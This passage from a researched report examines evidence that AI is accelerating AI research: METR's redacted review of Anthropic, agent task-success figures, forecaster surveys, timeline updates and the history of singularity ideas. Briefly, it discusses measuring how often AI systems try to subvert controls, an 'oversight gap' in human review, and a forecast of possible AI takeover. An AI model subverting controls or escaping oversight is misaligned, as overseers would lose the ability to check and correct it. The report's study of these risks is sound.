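Outsiders had doubted such surveys before. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that its staff survey provided little evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and the difficulty of giving well-calibrated answers to such questions. After Anthropic reported a fourfold productivity gain from an earlier Mythos model, Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, explained in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that such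 a gain would make Anthropic as well off with its AI tools as it would be with no AI and technical staff who did everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast. Redwood thought this very unlikely.

### What Anthropic removed

METR submitted about 100 pages to Anthropic, which had the right to redact non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could say that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its findings depended on that material, which they did. The public therefore has to trust METR's judgement more than METR thinks ideal. Even the METR and Anthropic researchers who saw the redacted evidence remain unsure how to fit it together.

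McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but defended them, saying the details are commercially sensitive and would give competitors "a roadmap" for going faster. That concern is reasonable if the finding is correct, but the redactions prevent readers from examining the case for the 80% figure or the analysis of bottlenecks. He also said that in the following weeks Anthropic would publish its own analysis of how fast it is progressing.

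Anthropic's public risk report of August was more cautious than the private version. It described a significant speed-up from AI, but less than a doubling of the pace of research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic considered more likely too high than too low, but then added that exceeding two overall seemed plausible. METR calculated 1.97 for one leading indicator from figures in that version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already passed the company's early-warning threshold for acceleration.

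Brinsa complains that the public received a verdict without the evidence. thezvi, by contrast, accepts the verdict and takes the redactions to mean that the unpublished case is stronger than the published one. He wants Congress to obtain the full report. Outsiders cannot tell whether he is right about the unpublished evidence, which METR says often had several plausible interpretations.

### How much of the work AI already does

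Companies also publish figures on how much of the work AI does, but these figures don't measure how fast the models improve.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) says that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic gives an index of the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic notes that its own models made the ratings.

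Neither percentage converts directly into a rate of progress. Suppose Claude did the 26% instantly and changed nothing else. The remaining work would take 74% of the old time, so the company would work about 1.35 times as fast. The actual effect could be much larger, because Claude also assists with work that people lead, and METR heard that most of the speed-up comes from this assistance. It could be smaller if Claude mainly leads tasks that were never delaying the next model.

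The 26% figure can be consistent with METR's finding that AI makes no highly significant contributions by itself. Humans still supervise the work that Claude leads, and that work may contain a smaller share of the important ideas.

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, under human direction, while people still set the research priorities. *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Help Net Security, September 2026) reports that more than half of OpenAI's successful agent tasks of four to eight hours still needed human intervention. That share does not distinguish between tasks where a person spent only a few minutes helping and tasks where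 a person supplied the decision on which the whole task depended.

OpenAI's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. An intern that meets the company's definition is a useful step towards that goal, but the definition covers only what the system can do and includes no measure of how much sooner the next model arrives.

### What outsiders can see

The public index shows much steadier progress than Anthropic's internal one. Epoch AI (September 2026) finds that the best score on its Capabilities Index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, a rise of about 16 points a year. If the pace had doubled, the rise would have been closer to 28 points a year.

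One reason for the difference is that Epoch follows the best public model from any company, whereas METR followed only Anthropic. In a hypothetical case where Anthropic's models started 12 points behind the frontier and caught up within a year, they would gain 26 points while the frontier gained 14. Their rate would be almost double the frontier's, even if the field had not accelerated. METR lists unusually low growth at Anthropic between 2023 and 2025 among the reasons its estimate may be too high.

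Unreleased models could also explain part of it. If models reach the public about six months after companies start using them, any acceleration will appear in the public index about six months late. If so, the public trend should steepen during 2027 as the models in METR's data, or their successors, are released. If the trend stays at about 14 points a year, the catching-up explanation becomes more likely, unless companies are not releasing their strongest models.

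Ramez Naam, a technology writer, is sceptical of the wider claim. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), he reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. These results are useful evidence because real tasks are closer to the company's daily work than benchmark questions are. They do not directly contradict METR's finding, because they concern a different company and measure the ability to do tasks, while METR measured how quickly a broad index was rising.

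Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on whole research projects. They took research questions from two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and gave them to agents running on Claude Opus 4.8. Because the papers were unpublished, the agents could not look up the answers, and the original authors, who knew the problems well, could judge the results. The agents did all the engineering, but the authors rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol turned out similarly.

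Two papers are a small sample, and Anthropic has since trained stronger models, but the result fits what METR heard inside the company. A researcher who can delegate all the engineering may work much faster while still having to supply the judgement that determined whether the agents' papers succeeded. This kind of help would speed up AI research without fully automating it.

### Why the figures disagree

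Much of the disagreement arises because the figures measure different things. Several of them could rise even if AI progress did not speed up.

| Measure | How it could rise without faster AI progress |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's benchmark trend | Models improve mainly on tasks that software can grade |
| Share of research that Claude leads | Staff hand over work that was not delaying the next model |
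| Share of merged code that Claude writes | Code gets cheaper while experiments still wait for chips |
| Productivity that staff report | Staff overrate the help, or take on extra work of little value |
| Tasks that OpenAI's "intern" can do | Agents finish tasks that people would otherwise have skipped |

Measurements can also understate how much AI speeds up research. A public benchmark can look steady while internal models improve faster, and AI can fail every test of completing a research project while still cutting months from the engineering. A failed attempt to produce a paper autonomously is therefore little evidence of how much AI helps human researchers. The share of code written by AI is likewise a poor measure of autonomy, even when it is rising.

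Of these measures, METR's comes closest to showing whether Anthropic's progress has accelerated, because it tracks the models that the research produces. Its supporting evidence is also the hardest for outsiders to check. Anthropic's progress on checkable tasks has probably sped up substantially, and AI is probably a major cause. The case for a similar acceleration across the industry seems weaker.

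### What companies should measure

Better data would not require anyone to publish trade secrets. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose 14 metrics, reasoning that no single one tracks automation well and that each can compensate for the weaknesses of others. They point out that existing benchmarks mostly test software engineering, not other parts of research such as generating ideas and choosing which to pursue. Benchmarks also don't measure the difficulty of fitting a tool into an organisation.

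Companies could fairly easily collect some of the proposed figures, such as the number of researchers, how they divide their computing power, and how much of the research budget goes on capital rather than pay. If AI is replacing research labour, spending should shift from salaries to computing. Records of how researchers spend their time would be more informative but harder to collect. If AI has taken over the coding, for instance, researchers should be spending more time choosing experiments or checking results.

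Randomised trials could address the weakness of staff surveys. A company could randomly assign comparable tasks to people with and without AI help, then measure how long the tasks took and how good the results were. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that such trials take significantly more effort than surveys. METR's summary of the data it received at Anthropic includes surveys, headcount and spending on agents, but mentions no trial of this kind.

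They also want to know whether people can still supervise the research. Their term "oversight gap" means the difference between the oversight the research needs and the oversight it gets. AI could narrow the gap by giving people time to check its work, or widen it by producing more experiments and code than they can review. Companies could count how often AI takes part in high-stakes decisions, how many of its errors reviewers miss, and how often AI systems try to subvert controls. A rise in both AI's share of important decisions and the number of defects would be a serious warning, even if research were not speeding up.

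Another proposal is to compare how much AI speeds up safety research with how much it speeds up capabilities research. If AI doubled the speed of capabilities research alone, safety work would fall further behind with each new model, whereas doubling both would leave safety work where it was relative to the models. METR's figure of 1.9 covers only capabilities research.

Chan and colleagues suggest that companies report sensitive data confidentially to governments, which would perhaps publish only industry-wide totals. That would partly address McCandlish's concern about giving competitors a roadmap. Industry totals would also help determine whether the acceleration at Anthropic is happening across the industry, which no study of a single company can establish.

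### The claim that there is no evidence

*Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, late November 2025) argued that sixty years of research had produced "exactly zero instances" of what Good described. It said that attempts at self-improvement had brought modest gains that levelled off after a cycle or two, and that people had devised every major advance in the design of AI systems. It also said that performance had followed smooth curves as companies spent more on computing power, with no sign of AI speeding up its own progress.

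The claims about autonomy have held up well. The 2026 survey by Zhang and colleagues also found no deployed system with convincingly strong self-improvement, and METR found that people make the most important research contributions at Anthropic. The claim that progress comes simply from companies using more computing power has held up less well. El Louadi wrote that if an intelligence explosion were under way, each improvement should take less human and computational effort over time. At Anthropic, scores have risen nearly twice as fast as before without faster growth in training compute, so each point gained has needed roughly half as much growth in that compute. This comparison excludes the chips that run experiments and AI agents, which may have become a larger part of the cost.

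El Louadi's graphs were weak evidence even in 2025. The line for observed progress shows no acceleration, but he calculated it from growth in training compute, using a known formula for how performance improves with compute, rather than from test results. The line would be smooth however well the models performed on tests, so it cannot show a speed-up from better methods.

In a second graph, annual research spending rises from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion, while yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, fall from 16.1 points to 3.6. Because MMLU scores cannot exceed 100%, gains have to shrink as models approach that limit, even if their abilities keep growing just as fast.

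Public data also provided evidence of acceleration by the end of that year. Epoch AI, in *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, used data up to December 2025 and found that the best score on its index grew about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. The data do not identify the cause, which could be better training methods devised by people. Still, El Louadi's description of progress without any acceleration was too strong, and the later evidence from Anthropic somewhat supports the idea that AI now contributes. The evidence still does not support the idea he mainly criticizes, a system that keeps redesigning itself without people.

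### A faster pace and a loop that sustains itself

A company's rate of progress can double once without continuing to increase. Suppose its models gained 10 points a year on some index before it adopted AI agents and 19 points a year afterwards. Over three years they would gain 57 points instead of 30, but their progress would still be linear. In a self-sustaining acceleration, the yearly gains would keep increasing, perhaps from 19 to 27 to 38, even if the company hired nobody and bought no more training chips.

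METR's data cover about one year after the change, which is too short to distinguish these paths with confidence. The data also come from a company whose computing resources were growing. METR could therefore show that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but not what would happen if that compute stopped growing. The growth models depend on the returns parameter for a fixed stock of chips, and no one has measured it.

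Part of the speed-up may come from adoption. Claude led almost none of Anthropic's research in February 2026 and about a quarter of it in August. Using existing agents in more teams can speed up research even if the agents stop improving, but only until every team uses them. After that, further acceleration has to come from better agents. A company could look for this acceleration by comparing successive models in teams that already rely on AI and checking whether each one speeds up research enough to offset the growing difficulty of the work.

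thezvi quotes Benjamin Todd's estimate that Claude will lead Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and could nearly automate it fully by the end of that year. The rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is a reason to take the estimate seriously, but companies probably hand over the easiest work first, and the remaining tasks include judgements that Kirgis and colleagues found agents get wrong. Full automation would still leave open whether each generation of models improved research enough to speed up the next, a question that extrapolations from the present trend tend to skip.

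METR looked for obstacles that might stop the acceleration, including limits on new algorithms, data, and chips for training and experiments. It saw no evidence of one large enough to prevent further progress over the next 12 months, and concluded that there is a significant risk of even faster acceleration. But its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times during the eleven weeks, and it has little confidence in its current view.

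## What AI researchers and forecasters expect

Nobody has measured whether AI's help with AI research will keep growing, so policymakers who need an answer now must rely partly on expert judgement. In 2008–09, a panel of leading researchers, convened by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence to consider the field's long-term future, was sceptical overall about an intelligence explosion. By November 2026, some well-informed people expected one in 2027, while others thought even human-level AI was decades away.

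### Interviews with 25 researchers

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 researchers to be interviewed for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Twenty-five agreed, and the interviews took place in August and September 2025 and lasted 40 to 60 minutes each. Seven of the 25 worked at frontier AI companies and four used to. Nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at nonprofits.

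Twenty of the 25 interviewees named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The most common reason, given in 18 interviews, was that it would speed up every other danger. In 17 interviews, people feared that laws and institutions would adapt too slowly. Only two people clearly dismissed the possibility of recursive self-improvement in AI, but technical doubts about explosive growth came up in 16 interviews. Interviewees mentioned computing power as a possible limit in 11 interviews and data in five.

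Most interviewees described a similar path, in which AI tools first speed up human researchers, then handle parts of a project under human direction, and finally run whole research cycles. They disagreed about how hard the last step would be. Fifteen distinguished coming up with research ideas from carrying them out, and often expected the first to be harder to automate. Two thought the real difficulty was judging ideas, since a model can easily produce thousands but must then pick out the few good ones.

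Company researchers mostly saw a clear path through steady improvements, while academics more often saw obstacles that would require conceptual breakthroughs. But one professor saw no obstacle to automating a PhD student's work, and one company researcher expected gradual change, with no moment when self-improvement would suddenly start to work.

The interviews also covered secrecy. Of the 20 people who gave a clear answer, ten expected companies to keep models that can do AI research for internal use, four expected public release, and six gave mixed answers. According to the paper's abstract, 17 of the 25 expected growing internal use, which is hard to reconcile with this breakdown. Those who expected secrecy mentioned competitive advantage and scarce chips, while those who expected release mentioned the companies' need for revenue. Interviewees disagreed about "red lines", limits that would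 trigger a strong response from developers or governments, but almost all favoured more transparency.

The figure of 20 out of 25 is weak evidence of what AI researchers in general think. Seven interviewees came from a literature search for terms such as "intelligence explosion", and eight from conference workshops on related topics. The other ten came through recommendations and contacts made in the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars programme, which trains AI safety researchers and funded the study. The team looked for dissenters, but these routes would rarely have reached researchers who had never thought about the subject.

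Field alone identified the themes in the transcripts. To classify each person's position, the team gave the anonymised transcripts one at a time to Claude, which could answer "unsure". The team did not measure how often a second reader would have classified people differently. The divide is between seven company researchers and nine academics, five of them PhD students, so reclassifying two or three people could noticeably change it.

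### Why company researchers and academics might differ

The interviewees offered several explanations for the divide. People with experience inside the companies stressed that they see progress more closely. One said that colleagues there remember how the arguments made against further progress two and four years earlier turned out to be false. If seeing progress more closely explains the divide, sceptics given the same information should move towards the company view. METR's assessment of Anthropic offers some support, since its staff had not expected a marked acceleration and most accepted that there was one after seeing the company's records. But METR's staff already studied this question professionally, so a better test would give sceptical professors similar access and record their forecasts before and after.

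Company researchers also mentioned a selection effect, in which strong believers in rapid progress tend to leave universities for the companies. In that case, the difference in views would exist before anyone saw an unreleased model. A survey could test this by following PhD students into their first jobs. If those who later join companies already differ from their classmates, selection is at work. If the two groups diverge only afterwards, the cause is more likely to be the company's culture or what people see there. Former employees are also informative because they have seen internal models but no longer work for the company. The four in this study had mixed views, but they are too few to settle the question.

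More sceptical interviewees pointed out that companies answer to investors and so have reason to exaggerate what their systems will do. However, the company researchers still described a clear path when speaking anonymously, so deliberate hype is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Financial interest can also shape sincere beliefs. Researchers could test for this by comparing the views of employees who hold a lot of company stock with those of employees who hold little, and by asking the same people again after they leave.

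Academics face pressure in the other direction. One PhD student said that raising the subject at a university risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot", and a company researcher said academics worry about losing funding. Yet the academics were also anonymous and still sounded more sceptical. Stigma may therefore affect what they spend time thinking about more than what they are willing to admit. Randomly assigning academics to answer a survey anonymously or under their own names would measure how much they censor themselves. Asking a random half to study the arguments before forecasting would show how much their forecasts depend on inattention.

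Policymakers should weigh insiders' forecasts according to why insiders hold them. If insiders know more than outsiders, governments should get access to what they know. If they joined AI companies because they already held these views, their agreement with each other is weaker evidence than it seems.

In the interviews, a professor at a Chinese university said that people on the social network Weibo consider an intelligence explosion impossible or years away, and that Chinese AI companies care mainly about profitable applications. Interviewees with European perspectives, particularly from Germany and the United Kingdom, described similar scepticism. Field and colleagues call these comparisons between countries speculative because they rest on so few people. They are not enough evidence for a government to judge what China's leading laboratories plan to do.

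### Larger surveys

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. It asks when "high-level machine intelligence" will exist, meaning AI that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers without help. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports the 2023 results, from 2,778 researchers. They estimated a 10% chance of such AI by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047, assuming science continues undisrupted. The date for a 50% chance was 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey.

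The next survey took place in December 2024, but the results did not appear until September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 people who had published at six leading venues in 2023, and analysed 1,580 responses. The 50% date had moved to 2042. The median respondent also gave a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power, up from 5% a year earlier. Company researchers are probably under-represented, because frontier companies now publish less at those venues. If company researchers expect faster progress than academics, as the interviews suggest, a more balanced sample would give earlier dates.

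The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and "superforecasters", people with strong records in forecasting tournaments. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports on a survey of the panel from April and May 2026. The median panelist gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel will agree that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it by 2050 and the median superforecaster by 2047. Under the survey's definition, AGI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

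Metaculus, a website that combines predictions from anyone who wants to take part, gives much earlier dates. In July 2026, its forecast was August 2028 for "weakly general AI", with about 1,800 forecasters, and October 2032 for the "first general AI system", with about 1,900. To meet the second definition, a system must pass harder tests, including a robotics test in which it assembles a model car.

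In a smaller online poll between 1 and 9 October 2026, the news site Cybernews asked 103 researchers specifically about recursive self-improvement, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. About 26% said it already exists, 21% expected it within two years, 35% expected it in three to 25 years, and 3% said it would never come. Even in a random sample of this size, the 26% could be off by eight or nine points either way.

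Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, made one of the most discussed individual forecasts in *Automating AI Research*, published in May 2026. He gives a roughly 60% chance that by the end of 2028 a frontier model will be able to train its own successor with no human involvement. Pressed for a figure for 2027, he says 30%. By his numbers, if this hasn't happened by the end of 2027, the chance that it happens in 2028 is 30/70, or about 43%.

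Clark says he reached this view reluctantly and from public information. He argues that AI research is mostly methodical engineering, in which researchers scale a system up, find what breaks, fix it and scale it up again. AI has become very good at that kind of work. On one Anthropic test, in which models try to make a small training program run faster, the average speed-up rose from 2.9 times in May 2025 to 52 times in April 2026. A person would need four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up. On another test, agents that fine-tuned small models scored 25% to 28%, compared with 51% for human experts.

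Tests like these are easier for AI than much of research because they have quick, clear scores. Clark acknowledges that AI hasn't yet shown the creativity that some research seems to need, so he considers 2028 more likely than 2027. He is more explicit than most forecasters about what would change his mind. If the event hasn't happened by the end of 2028, he will conclude that current methods have a fundamental deficiency.

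| Who forecast, and when | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 2,778 published AI researchers, 2023 | AI can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 50% by 2047 |
| The same researchers | Every occupation can be fully automated | 50% by 2116 |
| 1,580 published AI researchers, December 2024 | AI can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 50% by 2042 |
| The same researchers | Every occupation can be fully automated | 50% by 2098 |
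| Forecasting Research Institute experts, April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | Median 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| Metaculus users, July 2026 | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 |
| Metaculus users, July 2026 | "First general AI system" | October 2032 |
| Clark, May 2026 | A frontier model can train its successor without people | About 60% by the end of 2028 |

### How much of the spread comes from the question

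In December 2024, the same researchers gave dates 56 years apart depending on whether the question was about tasks or occupations. This is puzzling because occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people should be able to do every job. Neither question is about whether employers will adopt the machines. Portfolio reports that the surveyors don't know why the gap is so large, though differences in definitions and wording may contribute. Perhaps people think of a few abstract skills when they read "task" and of a nurse or a judge when they read "occupation". An official who quotes only one of the dates gives a misleading account of what researchers believe.

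AI Impacts also varies the form of the question. It asks some respondents for the year in which an event reaches a given probability, and others for the probability that it happens by a given year. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that framing a question differently substantially changes the answers.

The Forecasting Research Institute's median date of 2050 applies only if the panel agrees before 2100 that AGI exists, and the median estimate of that chance was 80%. If one person had given both median answers, their chance of agreement by 2050 would be half of 80%, or 40%, so their unconditional median would be later than 2050.

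That question also asks panelists to predict what other panelists will say, which can cause confusion. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* criticises how the Forecasting Research Institute presented another result from the same panel. Experts had estimated what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI progress had matched a "rapid" scenario, and the average answer was 23%. The institute first presented this as a 23% probability that the scenario would happen. But an expert certain that it would not happen might still expect 23% of colleagues to say that it had. The institute's *Introducing LEAP* now gives the result in the survey question's original wording.

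AGI could also exist long before researchers agree that it does. In the Cybernews poll, 22% of researchers said AGI already exists, under a definition that requires a system to match a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks.

Clark is forecasting a different event, the full automation of AI research, which could happen in 2028 without an intelligence explosion. It could also happen while robots still can't do every task more cheaply than people, in which case Clark and the typical AI Impacts respondent would both be right.

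Some disagreement would remain even with precise definitions. In a 2025 survey that the forecasting review describes, a quarter of experts gave an 81% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous unsolved questions in mathematics, by 2040. Another quarter gave only a 30% chance.

### How earlier forecasts have fared

Forecasters have both underestimated and overestimated AI progress. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters in a 2022 tournament put the chance of AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 2.3%, and experts put it at 8.6%. AI reached that level in July 2025. However, Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that forecasts for that year had overestimated progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the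 Future of AI Research* covered a survey designed to test whether AI-driven research would lead to an explosion of capabilities. It said recent benchmark results suggested that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

An older criticism is that AGI is always predicted to be 15 to 25 years away. The forecasting review reports this pattern, but from a limited set of predictions. The AI Impacts surveys fit it only partly. The date for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence was 45 years away in the 2016 survey, 24 years away in 2023 and 18 years away in 2024. The last two intervals fall within the 15-to-25-year range, but the interval shrank by 27 years in eight years, whereas under the pattern it would have stayed about the same. The next surveys will be more informative, because the pattern predicts that the interval will stop shrinking.

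80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviewed forecasts from five groups of experts and judged none of them especially reliable, although every group had shortened its estimates. If the groups are all reacting to the same new models, their shorter estimates do not independently confirm one another. Nobody has a track record of predicting AGI, because it has not arrived under any widely accepted definition, and forecasters who do well on shorter-term questions may not do well on this one.

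### One group's changing forecast

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting organisation, publishes unusually detailed accounts of how its forecasts change. It is best known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explains that the scenario was faster than the team's median forecast. By the time the scenario was published, lead author Daniel Kokotajlo had moved his median for the intelligence explosion from 2027 to 2028, and other members had later dates.

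The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had. A major reason was that the group now assumed less speed-up from AI before that point. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. The term refers to the point at which a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed Kokotajlo, and the length of tasks that AI could complete was growing faster than he had expected.

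By August the group was less satisfied with task length as a guide. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote that nobody knows what task length corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite length does. They added estimates based on software engineers' productivity and AI companies' revenue, and their forecast dates moved only slightly earlier.

METR's assessment changed the forecast much more. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), published on 10 November, predicts that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. It defines this roughly as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. It also gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work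 will arrive before 2028. Lifland's median for the superhuman researcher had previously been around 2030, according to thezvi in *Quickly, There's No Time*.

Less than three months earlier, the speed-up that METR's figures imply for November had a probability of under 4% in the group's most aggressive model. The error was in the same quantity that the group had revised downwards in December 2025. Other specialists were surprised too. Thezvi reports that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

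The new forecast uses several methods. Extending the recent trend in AI's research judgement gives a date between July and September 2027, while extending employees' reports of their own productivity gives mid-2028. The group also kept only the simulated futures from its existing model that matched METR's estimate, which gives a median of February 2027.

That agreement is less reassuring than it looks, because much of the evidence comes from one company and several methods depend on the same METR estimate. Selecting the matching futures is a reasonable way to update a model, but it relies on outcomes to which the model had given very low probability. If the model's structure is wrong, those futures may be a poor guide to what comes next. Lifland and colleagues call their search for what went wrong highly preliminary and reach no strong conclusion.

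The blogger thezvi expects rapid progress but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%, though not far below, and worries that some people are overreacting. Without a slowdown, he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He also reports that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, thinks an AI takeover could happen within six to twelve months and wants a pause. Thezvi warns that such "timelines" may refer to when a capability arrives, when it affects the world, or when people can no longer change course.

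### Why the same facts don't settle the argument

In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, brought together people from frontier companies, government, academia and civil society for a day and a half. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Builds AI*, report that participants often talked past each other because they had different models of how automation would proceed:

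- In the explosion model, AI does a growing share of research and each improvement speeds up the next. Productivity rises by perhaps 20% at first, then tenfold, a hundredfold and a thousandfold.
- In the fizzle model, AI also does a growing share, but the extra research yields too little to keep the process going, and capabilities level off fairly early.
- In the Amdahl's law model, which takes its name from a rule about computer performance, AI speeds up some activities while the ones it cannot do hold back the whole.
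- In the expanding pie model, progress may be very fast, but it keeps creating new kinds of work that only people can do.

In all four models, AI does more and more AI research in the early years, so Anthropic's report that Claude's share of leading roles had reached 26% is consistent with each of them.

Each side can also explain away evidence against its view, as Toner and colleagues illustrate with hypothetical examples. Someone who expects slow progress might point out that models struggle to use a mouse and keyboard, and someone who expects fast progress could reply that better software will soon fix this. If the latter cites the growing share of tasks that AI can do, a sceptic could answer that these are the tasks easiest to specify and check.

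A dispute from autumn 2026 shows the same problem, even though the data are better. The autumn edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often agents complete real research tasks at the company without human help. For tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, the success rate rose from 13% in March to 35% in October. The rate also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

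In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue against forecasts of imminent superintelligence. He argues that the length of real tasks OpenAI's agents can complete with an 80% success rate grew far more slowly from June to October than those forecasts implied. This is a serious objection to using benchmark task lengths as a measure of real work. But success on the four-to-eight-hour tasks nearly tripled in seven months, which suggests that progress has not plateaued. People will expect progress to slow if they think the remaining failures involve a harder kind of problem, but not if they think the next model will fix them.

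People who agree about benchmark results can draw different conclusions from them. Epoch AI points out that a forecaster who considers benchmarks a poor guide to AGI may expect rapid gains on them but still expect AGI late. Workshop participants similarly disagreed about whether AI that can automate AI research would quickly become good at other work. Some thought it obviously would. Others expected a delay while companies collected data and ran slow experiments in each new field.

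Despite these differences, the workshop's participants broadly agreed that an intelligence explosion is possible and justifies preparing now. They had chosen to spend a day and a half on the subject, so their agreement may not extend to the wider field.

Some evidence could still distinguish the models. If researchers keep discovering new tasks that only they can do, that would support the expanding pie model. Toner and colleagues also rank research work by level, from engineering up through running experiments and generating ideas to setting strategy. They suggest tracking how long AI takes to move from one level to the next, but they knew of no benchmarks for the top two. AI may not show clear progress at those levels until shortly before it can automate the whole research process, which would leave little time for a government that had waited for proof.

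## Studies of who produces the discourse

The Georgetown workshop drew people who already cared about the subject, and such people also produce much of the writing about the singularity. A fairly small circle developed the modern version of the idea, raised money for it and carried it into AI companies. Scholars and critics have studied who these people are and what they stand to gain, and some critics cite this as a reason to reject the idea.

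### From a mailing list to AI companies

In the late 1980s and early 1990s the Extropians, a group of technology enthusiasts, hoped that science would let people live indefinitely and settle space. They formed the first organised movement for transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to go beyond ordinary human limits. One of them, Mark Plus, coined "singularitarian" in 1991 for a person who believes in the singularity. The 1998 email debate with Vinge came out of the same circle. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom were also on the Extropians' mailing list.

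Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000. He wanted to hasten the singularity, but within eight months he began to worry that a very intelligent machine would not automatically be benevolent. The institute turned to making AI safe and later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Kurzweil's followers stayed more hopeful. In 2009 Singularity University opened at a NASA research centre in Silicon Valley to prepare future leaders for accelerating change.

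The worried version of the singularity idea gained an academic base in 2005, when Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. For years the institute shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism, the main organisation of a movement that uses evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good. Some effective altruists concluded that the far future matters most, because most of the people who will ever live may live then. This view got the name longtermism in 2017. Longtermists give very high priority to preventing human extinction, and many came to see AI as its most likely cause.

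Émile Torres, a philosopher and former member of this movement who now opposes it, traces its links to AI companies in Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* (2023). Jaan Tallinn, who helped build Skype, was an early investor in DeepMind and co-founded the Future of Life Institute and an organisation at Cambridge, both of which study threats to humanity's survival. DeepMind's founders met another early investor, Peter Thiel, through the Singularity Institute's annual conference. Thiel then helped Sam Altman and Elon Musk start OpenAI in 2015, and former OpenAI executives later founded Anthropic. Some of the people who feared superintelligence therefore also wanted to build it, and the two groups knew each other from the beginning.

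In Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru recalls that many people in her field laughed when Elon Musk first compared AI to the devil. She says she could avoid believers in superintelligence then, but that they are now at the forefront of the field's funding.

This history explains how the idea reached the companies better than it explains where the idea came from. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* quotes a 1960 essay in which Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, warned that machines would come closer to dominating people as they grew more capable. Turing and Good also wrote decades before the Extropians existed.

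### The singularity as religion

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, made the most detailed comparison between singularity writing and religious belief in his book *Apocalyptic AI* (2010). He compared popular books by Kurzweil, the roboticist Hans Moravec and others with ancient Jewish and Christian texts about the end of the world. In both, the writers feel alienated from a world in which good struggles with evil, and expect a far better world to replace it. They also expect the faithful to receive new bodies. In the ancient texts, God brings about the change. Moravec and Kurzweil expect it to come from the evolution of technology, with people escaping their bodies by moving their minds into machines.

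Geraci also argued that these books raise the prestige of robotics and AI and help the field attract money.

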